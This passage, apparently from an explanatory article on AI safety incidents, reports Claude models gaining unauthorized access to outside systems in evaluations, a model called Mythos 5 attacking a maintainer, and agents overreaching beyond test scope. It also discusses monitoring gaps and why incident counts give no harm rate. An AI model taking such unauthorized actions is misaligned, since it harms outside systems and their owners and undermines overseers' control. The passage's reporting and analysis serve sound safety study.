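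*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents that had occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the AISI case more harshly and called Mythos 5's behavior there severe. The false information about internet access partly excuses the models in Anthropic's tests, but the replay makes a similar excuse for Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer much less convincing.

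Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a third explanation in Scientific American: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." This fits AISI's test well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts two weeks before the intrusion and its staff let the evaluations continue or resume. Monitoring limits harm only if someone has the authority to stop a run and uses it.

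### Why incidents give no rate of harm

People report the failures they notice but seldom the tasks that an agent with the same tools completed safely, so a list of incidents can't show how often a tool leads to harm.

Incident rates vary enormously, even where the total number of runs is known. In AISI's test, agents overreached in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic first found three incidents, or about one in 47,000, among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. When it widened the search to 481 million transcripts, it found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to about one in 120 million.

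These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to cause harm in ordinary work. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge with safeguards switched off, and its runs weren't independent because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Anthropic's larger collection includes many evaluations and training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. The threshold for an incident also differed. AISI counted any action beyond the test's scope, while Anthropic looked for unauthorized access to real systems and cases of similar severity.

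The incidents don't provide a rate per tool either. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access, so the test had no comparison group without it. A tool can also appear in many incidents just because most agents have it. If 90% of agents had a command line and it made no difference to safety, it would still appear in about 90% of incidents.
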